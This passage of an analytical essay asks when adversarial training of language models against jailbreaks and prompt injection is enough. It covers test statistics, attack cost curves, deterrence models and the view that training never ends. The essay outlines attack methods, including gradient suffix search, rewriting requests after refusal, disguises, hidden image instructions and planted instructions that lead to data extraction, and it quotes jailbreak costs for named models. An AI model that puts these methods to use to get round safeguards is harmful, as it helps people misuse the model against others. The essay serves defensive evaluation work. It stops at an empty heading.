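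Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The test is useful for detecting a failure that happens once in a hundred requests, since a model with that failure rate would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. But a model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass 59% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million independent prompts.

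Real prompts are rarely independent, because testers often write many variations on one template. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If prompts come in groups of 25 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%.

Attackers who adapt create a bigger problem for the count. In Kaur's view, 100 prompts make up only one trial if the attacker chose each in light of the last reply, and a second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Ten trials without a success give an upper limit of 26% on the success rate per trial, even if they involved a thousand prompts.

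### Estimating the kinds of attack nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. Testers can learn more by also recording which kinds of attack they found and how often each came up. If most kinds have appeared many times, testers have probably found most of the kinds their search is likely to turn up. If many have appeared only once, they have probably missed others.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula while working on the German Enigma ciphers. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

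$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations. Suppose a tester has collected 2,000 successful attacks and sorted them into families, and ten of the families have one member each. The estimated chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new family is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. To see why this works, set aside each of the 2,000 attacks in turn and ask whether the other 1,999 include its family. In exactly ten cases they do not, so an attack drawn in the same way as the others would have looked new 0.5% of the time.

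In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He borrowed the method from ecology, where researchers use a sample of insects to estimate how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a path, the route an input takes through the program's code. An undiscovered crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals one, which Böhme calls the residual risk, is at most the chance that it reveals any new species. The method is useful even when nothing has crashed, because ordinary inputs also reveal new paths.

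His main example is a week of fuzzing on a library that decodes images. The total number of paths comes from Chao1, an ecological formula that also uses $f_2$, the number of species seen exactly twice. If $S$ species have been seen, it estimates the total as

$$\hat S_{\text{total}}\approx S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, including 447 found only once and 70 found twice. The formula gives an estimate of about 1,427 unseen paths, so the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the estimated total.

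| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

Böhme suggests that a tester would reasonably continue after 12 hours and stop after 24. Six more days raised the estimated share of paths found only to 99.7%, and no input ever crashed the program. The early estimate of the total was rough. The figures at 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths, but the estimate after a week was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392.

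This method is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear what counts as a species. A tool can record the path a program takes, but nobody has an equally clear way to tell whether two prompts work by the same means. If every wording counts as its own species, nearly all species will appear only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one will be close to 100%. If the tester uses five broad families instead, all five will soon have many members and the estimate will fall to zero. Böhme's framework also requires that the same input always belong to the same species, but a language model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The tester can treat the model's random choices as part of the input, but this makes the number of possible inputs much larger.

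### When the search learns as it goes

Good-Turing assumes that inputs are drawn the same way throughout. Many fuzzers break this assumption by saving any input that reaches new code and generating variations on it. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates of risk are much too low for these fuzzers. As the fuzzer builds on saved inputs, its chance of finding a particular bug rises, but the estimate still gives weight to the earlier period when that chance was lower. An engineer who relied on the estimate might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

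Errors in the other direction are also common. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) studied fuzzers that do not learn, using individual pieces of code as the species. One run may enter a new part of the program and pass through a thousand new pieces at once. In their illustration, 1,021 pieces have been seen exactly once after 100 runs, so Good-Turing gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 3%.

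On eight real programs, the median error of this estimate was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. Testers who stopped once the estimate reached a chosen level would have wasted about seven times as much time with Good-Turing. Both methods were far worse at estimating the chance of finding a bug, because most new code has no bug. On four programs with known bugs, even the improved estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times too high on average. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but an error this large could keep a developer testing long after the real risk had become acceptable.

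In adversarial training, the attacker learns between rounds and developers repair the defender, so results from round 5 don't describe either side in round 20. One correction Böhme and colleagues proposed for fuzzing is to count only what has happened since the fuzzer last saved a new input. The equivalent for a language model would be to freeze the attacker and the defender and draw a fresh sample of attacks. This gives a cleaner estimate, but only for that version of the attacker.

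### Forecasting rare failures in language models

A prompt that a model refuses in testing may still work one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts than anyone tested. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful output, then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

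In their model, this growth follows a regular pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works one time in $10^6$, and the best in 1,000 works one time in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The best prompt in 10,000 should therefore work about one time in 460, and the best in 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester could see this coming without observing a single harmful reply, provided there is a way to measure the small probabilities.

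Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because they could read this directly from the model without sampling many replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the prompts.

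In a smaller experiment using replies that Claude 3.5 Haiku actually generated, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. These forecasts are useful warnings, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a stopping criterion. If the forecast is one in 10,000, the true rate could be one in 1,000, and a fair number of forecasts were further off.

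Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to produce one, because small chances add up over many prompts, just as they do when one prompt is tried repeatedly.

Even rarer failures require different methods. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied failures that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They used very small language models, with one to four layers, and defined a failure as the model choosing a particular next word or word fragment. Methods that search for inputs that cause the failure often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

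Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a sample of the model's internal states, keeps those closest to causing the failure, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the sample passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. This method was often more accurate than the best earlier one, which tended to overestimate. But when they scored underestimates as much worse than overestimates, the earlier method could score better, so the choice of estimator depends partly on which error would do more harm. Their method also relies on an approximate description of the model's internal states, and nobody has shown that it works at the size of a commercial model.

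### Attackers who draw differently

All of these estimates depend on how the tester chooses attacks. A real attacker chooses differently, and changes approach after seeing what fails. Kaur shows that a test with no failures does not, alone, put an upper limit on the failure rate in use. The model might fail on a type of input that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly everything a particular attacker sends. Adding more prompts of the same sort would not help. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and say that they did not study attackers who adapt.

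An estimate based on the fixed set of attacks reported for Meta SecAlign could not have predicted how often an adaptive search would succeed. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several search methods the same number of queries to an open OpenAI model. Human experts found 12 vulnerabilities, a set of templates found 18, and an earlier automated method found 23. Their own method found 47 and was still finding new ones after the others had levelled off. Someone using only one of the weaker methods could have concluded that few vulnerabilities remained. Similarly, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach.

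One reply is to make a narrower claim. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme interprets the residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds something the tester missed, if the attacker has neither more resources nor a more efficient search tool than the tester. A certificate would state these conditions. The narrower claim is reasonable when the developer's budget is far larger than the attacker's. But the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker with fewer resources can still have a better idea, so the claim must also assume that the attacker searches in a similar way to the tester.

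Another option is to assume a limit on how much the attacker's choice of inputs differs from the tester's. If an attacker is at most 1,000 times as likely as the tester to try any given input, then the attacker's chance of success per attempt is at most 1,000 times the tester's. A risk of 0.8 in a million for the tester is then at most 0.8 in a thousand for the attacker. For casual misuse, a developer might be able to justify such a limit with data on what users send. The limit is much harder to justify for a determined attacker, who can find one prompt that works and send nothing else.

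Testers can also sample attackers instead of prompts. Each independent campaign by a skilled, adaptive attacker then counts as one observation, and the result applies to attackers like those who took part. By the rule of three, 59 campaigns must all fail before the upper limit drops to 5%. Kaur argues that strong campaigns can still be worthwhile. Suppose a campaign would break a badly protected model 90% of the time and a well-protected one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is badly protected by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, an ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign would break even the well-protected model 85% of the time, one failure reduces the odds by only a third. Testers therefore need to try the same procedure on models whose weaknesses they already know, but Kaur found that laboratories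 almost never report such trials.

Developers can also collect data from real attackers. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to a model in use, where developers can update the forecasts as users' prompts change. Majumdar and Chavan list reports of real incidents alongside automated tests and human testers as ways to discover attacks. Each method can miss some attacks as long as, for every attack, at least one method keeps a sufficient chance of finding it. Incident reports cover attacks that the developer's testers would never have thought of, but they arrive only after someone has done harm.

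Once every attack on the list has a lasting repair, it makes no difference which one the attacker tries, so the coverage theorem does not depend on how the attacker chooses. But applying the theorem requires a value for $e$, the chance of meeting the rarest attack, and Good-Turing estimates only the combined chance of meeting any undiscovered kind. A combined chance of one in a million could come from a single attack that testers meet once in a million attempts, or from a thousand attacks that they meet once in a billion attempts each. An attacker needs only one of the thousand, but by the stopping formula, testers would need about 3,300 times as many attempts to clear them all as to clear the single attack.

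## The view that training ends when attacks cost too much

Training a system to resist every attack on a list can take more rounds than any developer could run, so some researchers set a lower target. They would call training sufficient once a specified attacker rarely succeeds within its budget, or would have to spend more than success is worth. The developer accepts that some attacks still work at that point.

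Much of computer security already relies on this reasoning. Anyone could in principle break a cipher by guessing its key, but with a good cipher, guessing would take far longer than any attacker can wait. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to measure language models the same way, by what security engineers call the work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break a system.

### Why the budget belongs in the claim

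Suppose a developer reports that attacks succeed 0.1% of the time. If every try is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } n \text{ tries})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.001$, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success in ten tries, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. After 5,000 tries, success is almost certain. To keep the chance below 5% over 1,000 tries, the developer would have to cut the success rate per try to about one in 19,500.

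The chance of success is rarely the same on every try. Suppose half of all harmful requests never succeed and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time. The average is still 0.1% per try, but after 1,000 tries on each request, 43% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, instead of 63%. An attacker who learns from failures may do better than either figure, because its chance of success rises over successive tries.

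At a success rate of 0.1% per try, an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, which costs $50 if each try costs five cents. The attack is worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than $50. A developer can raise this cost without further training. If it closes an account after ten suspicious requests and a new account costs $20, the average cost rises to about $2,050.

### Risk plotted against computing power

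Counting tries treats them all as if they took the same amount of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure the computation an attack uses, in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). For each number of tries from one to ten, they record the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation spent per request. They plot these two values against each other to get a risk-compute curve, which they summarize by the amount of computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%. If the rate never reaches 50%, they record that amount as infinite.

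They ran three kinds of attack on small open models. One uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters to append to the request. Another has a second model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third, which takes the least compute, picks from eight ready-made ways to disguise the request. The table shows results for one model, Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of its training. Each cell gives the trillions of operations needed for a 50% success rate, with the success rate after ten tries in brackets.

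| Stage of training | Gradient search | Rewriting by a model | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any safety training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After imitating example answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After training on preferred answers | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

The model was hardest to attack after the second stage, and the later stages halved the cost of the cheapest attack. A developer who tested the model after the second stage and then kept training would have released a weaker model than the one that passed. The table also shows why a high cost for one attack gives little protection. After the second stage, two of the three attacks never reached 50%, but an attacker could use the third.

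Larger models had the same weakness. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the cost of gradient search rose 20-fold. The cost of the disguises rose only 2.8-fold, and they still succeeded on 94% of requests.

Which of two models is safer can also depend on the attacker's budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. Against the rewriting attack, the original resisted better at low budgets and the safety-trained version at higher ones. Against gradient search, the extra training raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this increase to training on attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that gradient search finds.

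None of these costs would deter anyone. Running gradient search on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. If an hour of processor time costs $2, a request costs about ten cents. The models tested are much weaker than commercial ones. Attacks adapted to a particular defence would probably have lowered the costs further, but Ehghaghi and colleagues did not use them. The curves are more useful for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is safe.

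### Spending enough to deter an attacker

Whether a work factor is high enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorem concerns repairing every attack, but they also ask how much a defender should spend when it cannot repair them all. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to spending on testing and repair, and the attacker sees that commitment before deciding how hard to search.

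Both sides race to find the same vulnerability. The defender finds it at a rate $m$, so a rate of 2 per month means an average wait of half a month. An attacker who puts in effort $a$ finds it at a rate $ra$, where $r$ measures how productive that effort is. If the defender wins, the opportunity disappears. If the attacker wins, the exploit works until the defender repairs the damage, which takes $1/\mu$ on average. The attacker gains $v$ for each unit of time the exploit works and pays $c$ for each unit of effort, so its average profit is

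$$U(a)=\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-ca$$

The first fraction is the value of winning and the second is the chance of winning. Each extra unit of effort improves that chance by less than the one before. If even the smallest effort loses money, then so does any larger one, and the attacker stays away. The slope of $U$ at zero effort is $vr/(m\mu)-c$, so this happens exactly when

$$m\mu\;\ge\;\frac{vr}{c}$$

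Deterrence depends only on the product of the two rates, so a defender can make up for slow testing with fast repair. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, $v=4$ and $r=c=1$, so the threshold is 4.

| Discovery rate | Repair rate | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
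| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either rate lowers the chance of compromise by the same amount, but doubling the repair rate also halves how long each compromise lasts. Doubling both removes the incentive to attack, although the vulnerability may remain.

Deterrence can cost more than it saves. In the same example, the defender loses 8 for each unit of time it is compromised. Full deterrence is its best choice only if raising the discovery rate by one costs at most 1, or raising the repair rate by one costs at most 0.25. If those increases cost 1.5 and 2 respectively, the defender does best to improve both rates a little and accept a one-in-three chance of compromise. A developer can therefore reach the point where more testing isn't worth the money while attacking is still worthwhile for attackers.

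Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured $m$, $r$ or $v$ for a real language model. The assumption that the attacker's gain grows with time fits someone who uses a hijacked email agent until the company notices. But someone who extracts a password or instructions for a weapon gets the full benefit immediately. If that benefit is a lump sum $V$, the same calculation gives $m\ge Vr/c$. The repair rate no longer appears in the condition, so only finding the vulnerability first can deter the attacker.

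### How attack and defence costs grow

If a developer doubles its spending on adversarial training, the cost of a successful attack might double or barely change. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) made the first large public measurement of this relationship. They trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. They compared the computation used for adversarial training with the computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate.

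At every model size studied, when the defender doubled its computation, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. The relation was roughly a power law, with the attacker's computation proportional to the defender's raised to some power below 1. If that power were one half, making attacks require ten times as much computation would take 100 times as much adversarial training. A developer can still make attacks require more computation, but each further increase takes more training than the last.

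The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, although each round used more computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it. This extrapolates from models that are very small by today's standards, and it assumes that the attacker keeps using the same methods.

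In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) registered an explicit stopping rule before looking at the outcomes, then tested it on Howe and colleagues' data. Training counts as sufficient when the attack success rate is at or below 10% at two consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model that Howe and colleagues had tested) and accuracy on ordinary inputs stays within two percentage points of its starting value. Every attack in the test gets 128 steps of gradient search, so the rule specifies both a success rate and an attack budget.

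On the spam task, all 16 runs met the rule, two for each of eight model sizes. The computation needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much adversarial training. The computation for the models' original training grew in proportion to their size, so the share used for defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponent was 0.58 with a stricter target of 5%, 0.47 with a looser target of 20%, and 0.61 without the check at the next checkpoint.

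This is encouraging for a developer who worries that defence will become unaffordable, but the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest only five, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks these differences probably inflated the cost for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models, which all had the same procedure, give an exponent of 0.25, but the interval from −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion.

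The result also covers only classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, tested on the same type of attack they were trained against. When the defender trained on random strings instead, no model of any size met the rule against gradient search, whose success rate never fell below 15%. The exponent therefore describes one defence against one attack and could be quite different for a chatbot.

The findings of Howe and colleagues and of Canale are compatible because they make different assumptions about the attacker's effort. Canale's attacker always gets 128 steps, while Howe and colleagues let the attacker use more compute as the defence improves. A model can therefore meet Canale's rule but fail against someone who runs the search for longer. Canale cites later work in which attack success follows a power law in the number of samples. In another study he cites, the growth is either polynomial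 or exponential, depending on whether the attacker uses prompt injection. Neither result suggests a point at which further attempts stop helping.

### Hours of expert work

Computation is a poor measure of the effort that goes into attacks people devise by hand. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, instead records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute says this time rose about 40-fold for requests related to biological misuse between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it rose from roughly ten minutes to seven hours.

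The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Protection also varied by type of request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gains to companies' work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not much harder to break.

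Measuring attacks in expert hours captures the creativity and adaptation that fixed attacks lack, and hours convert easily into money. At $200 an hour, seven hours of work costs $1,400. But the measure depends on who does the work, and the time to a first success varies widely by chance. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, a single search that took seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 276 hours for the average time. A 40-fold rise is large enough to be a convincing trend, but establishing a threshold such as "at least five hours" would require many separate searches by different people.

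*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates in dollars what an attacker would pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken in the same tests. An attacker who can choose among models will use the cheapest to break. A company that makes its own model expensive to attack therefore protects itself from being the source of the harm but may do little to prevent it.

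FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which is realistic because it consists entirely of defences that some developers already use. A developer with weak safeguards would improve by following it. Checking whether a developer has these defences is easier than measuring the cost of an attack, but someone still has to attack the finished system to learn how well the defences work.

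### Conditions for releasing a model

Companies have tended to describe their safeguards without fully specifying the attacker. Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only one technique, and if even 1% of attempts get through, a persistent attacker will probably succeed.

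Outside testing is not a fixed condition for release either. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first letting the UK AI Security Institute test it. The company had never bypassed the institute before, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

Two months later, Anthropic went further than most companies have by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that developers can never reduce risks to precisely zero but thinks they can make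 them very small, which fits the idea of an acceptable level of risk.

This is a condition for release, and it concerns the right thing, but the explanation includes no success rate, attacker budget or number of expert hours that would end the pause. Amodei's condition for extending the company's six-week delay is similar, since it depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic may well have precise internal targets, and it could have reasons to keep them from attackers. But without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifiers have met the standard or the company has changed the standard. Anthropic could address this by showing the targets to the outside evaluators who, according to CyberScoop, now work inside the company with access similar to that of employees.

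### Cheaper attacks, shared attacks and attackers who will pay anything

The cost of an attack may fall after it is measured. Computing gets cheaper, attackers automate work that experts used to do, and they can develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the last of these by running gradient search on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and then trying the resulting attacks on one with 8 billion. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. More searching on the small model did not raise that figure much, so this shortcut had a limit, at least for that pair of models.

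Falling attack costs are a strong reason to retest. If the cost of attacks halved every year, a model that cost $14,200 to break would cost less than $1,000 to break after four years. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, if the attacker's costs halve, the defender needs twice the product of discovery and repair rates. When they lowered the attacker's costs far enough, the defender did better to spend all its extra money on faster repair and none on deterrence. A claim based on cost should therefore come with an expiry date, or with a commitment to measure again when new attack methods appear.

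Sharing damages the argument more, because people can use an attack without doing the work of finding it. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. The developer should therefore compare the effort of finding an attack with its total value to everyone who might use it before it is fixed. In the deterrence game, this means a larger $v$ and a higher threshold.

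Fast repair is the best defense against the sharing of jailbreaks, since a published jailbreak that stops working within a day is of little use to most people. For this to work, the developer must notice the attack and be able to change the system. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot repair copies already in circulation. Davies found these models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, even without counting this inability to repair them.

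The hardest case is an attacker who would give almost anything to succeed, such as a group planning a biological attack. No defence can make the attempt unprofitable for such a group, so the part of the criterion that compares cost with value no longer applies, but the part about budgets does. A small group may still lack the money, skill or time to succeed. A government might have all three, and a developer would then have to exclude it from the claim or rely on other protections.

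Budgets also have to account for the number of attackers. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%. For a harm that must not happen even once, the limit on each attacker's chance of success has to be far lower than it first appears.

Current figures fall far short of that standard. A group that could carry out a biological attack could presumably also find seven hours of expert time, or $14,200. It would have other expenses besides the jailbreak, and the laboratory work might still stop it, but then the difficulty of that work would be providing most of the protection. The same figures are much more reassuring for casual misuse, where people give up after a few refusals.

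## The view that training never ends

Any target based on the cost of attacks needs new measurements as attacks get cheaper. Some developers and security agencies go further and treat adversarial training as maintenance that continues as long as the system is in use.

Bullwinkel and colleagues take this view after testing more than 100 products at Microsoft. They reject the idea that technical advances alone could "solve" AI safety, partly because people make mistakes, well-funded attackers can beat any system, and the rules a system must follow will change. They are still fairly optimistic. They expect prompt injection to become like buffer overflows, a software flaw that caused widespread trouble in the early 2000s and that engineers have since largely contained but not eliminated.

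David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more technical reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and documents as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but it doesn't create that separation, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as reliably as SQL injection.

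OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and expects to keep working on it for years. Shi and colleagues, who hardened Gemini at Google DeepMind, doubt that anyone could list every attack. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem" but is more hopeful, looking forward to agents that can handle valuable tasks without significant risk from it. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate to about 1%, which Anthropic still called a meaningful risk.

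A later model, Claude Opus 5, did better as a browser agent, with attacks failing in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, the true success rate of attacks in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. These results suggest that training can make attacks much less likely to succeed even without a barrier between instructions and data, but they don't show that attackers have no new methods left to find.

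There are three arguments for continuing adversarial training indefinitely: no fixed defence can cover every input, new abilities make new attacks possible, and attackers keep learning after release.

### Whether a fixed defence can cover every input

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, offers a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is enough. Guardrails are the rules and filters that determine what a system may accept or produce. He models them as a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He then adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

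The proof starts from the fact that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence. For any number $n$, only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

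Suppose the checker could verify this statement for at least one forbidden prompt. Then a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The length of this program is fixed except for the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For a large enough $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program shorter than $n$ bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

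Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know this to block the prompt. For example, the theorem applies to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", but a simple text search enforces that policy perfectly. The proof also assumes a way to recognize forbidden prompts, since the program in it has to search through them.

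Vassilev also covers systems that limit the length of a prompt, and points out that nobody has the resources to test every string within that limit. This is a stronger argument against relying on a fixed defence, but it rests on limited resources for testing and doesn't need Gödel's theorem.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce every possible text, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it.

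No algorithm can identify exactly the programs that would delete a user's files, although one can check for banned phrases. Any program that deletes nothing can be changed to delete the files when it finishes. The new program does harm only if the original one finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes. A filter that blocks all the harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

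Amer and colleagues set out the limits of this result. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. A filter with infinitely many possible errors can also make them rarely in practice. For example, it could pass the harmless outputs on a long list of common outputs and block everything else. It would never let a harmful output through and would rarely interfere with ordinary use. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but developers cannot use it to predict how often attacks will succeed.

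### What a sequence of updates can achieve

Majumdar and Chavan reply to Vassilev by letting the defence change. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list, and after round $t$ the defence covers the first $t$ of them. Every version misses infinitely many attacks, but every version from the $n$th onwards covers the $n$th attack. A sequence of defences can therefore cover each attack eventually, although no single version covers them all.

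The same approach works for programs that delete files. In round $t$, a developer could take the first $t$ programs on a list of all programs, run each for $t$ steps in isolation, and block any that tried to delete something. This would eventually block every harmful program and never block a harmless one. However, a program that has run for a million steps without trying to delete anything may still try on the next step, so the developer would never know that the blocklist was complete.

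The reply fails when the attacker can choose which attack to use. After round $t$, attack number $t+1$ still works, and an attacker who knows it can use it immediately. Majumdar and Chavan accept this, since their theorem for growing lists allows an open attack at every moment. Both the reply and the theorem assume that testers eventually find each attack and that repairs last.

In practice, the two sides recommend much the same thing. Vassilev advises developers to search for new adversarial prompts and update their guardrails, because a prompt that gets past the old guardrails may fail against the updated ones.

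### New abilities bring new attacks

The limits on perfect filters would apply even to a system that never changed. New abilities also make new attacks possible, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several. Larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't, so an attacker can hide a request in the encoding. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were also generally better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may make them easier to jailbreak.

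Images can give attackers another route. Microsoft's testers found that a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests in the text but often complied when they put malicious instructions inside a picture. Tools add more routes and increase the possible damage. In one operation, the testers used planted instructions to make an application write a script, which they then ran to extract private user data.

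Some attacks bypass the language model. One video-processing application relied on an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a malicious file to reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Adversarial training would not have helped, because the flaw was in ordinary software.

When developers add a new ability, such as image input, they at least know that their earlier tests did not cover it and that they should resume training.

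### Attackers keep learning after release

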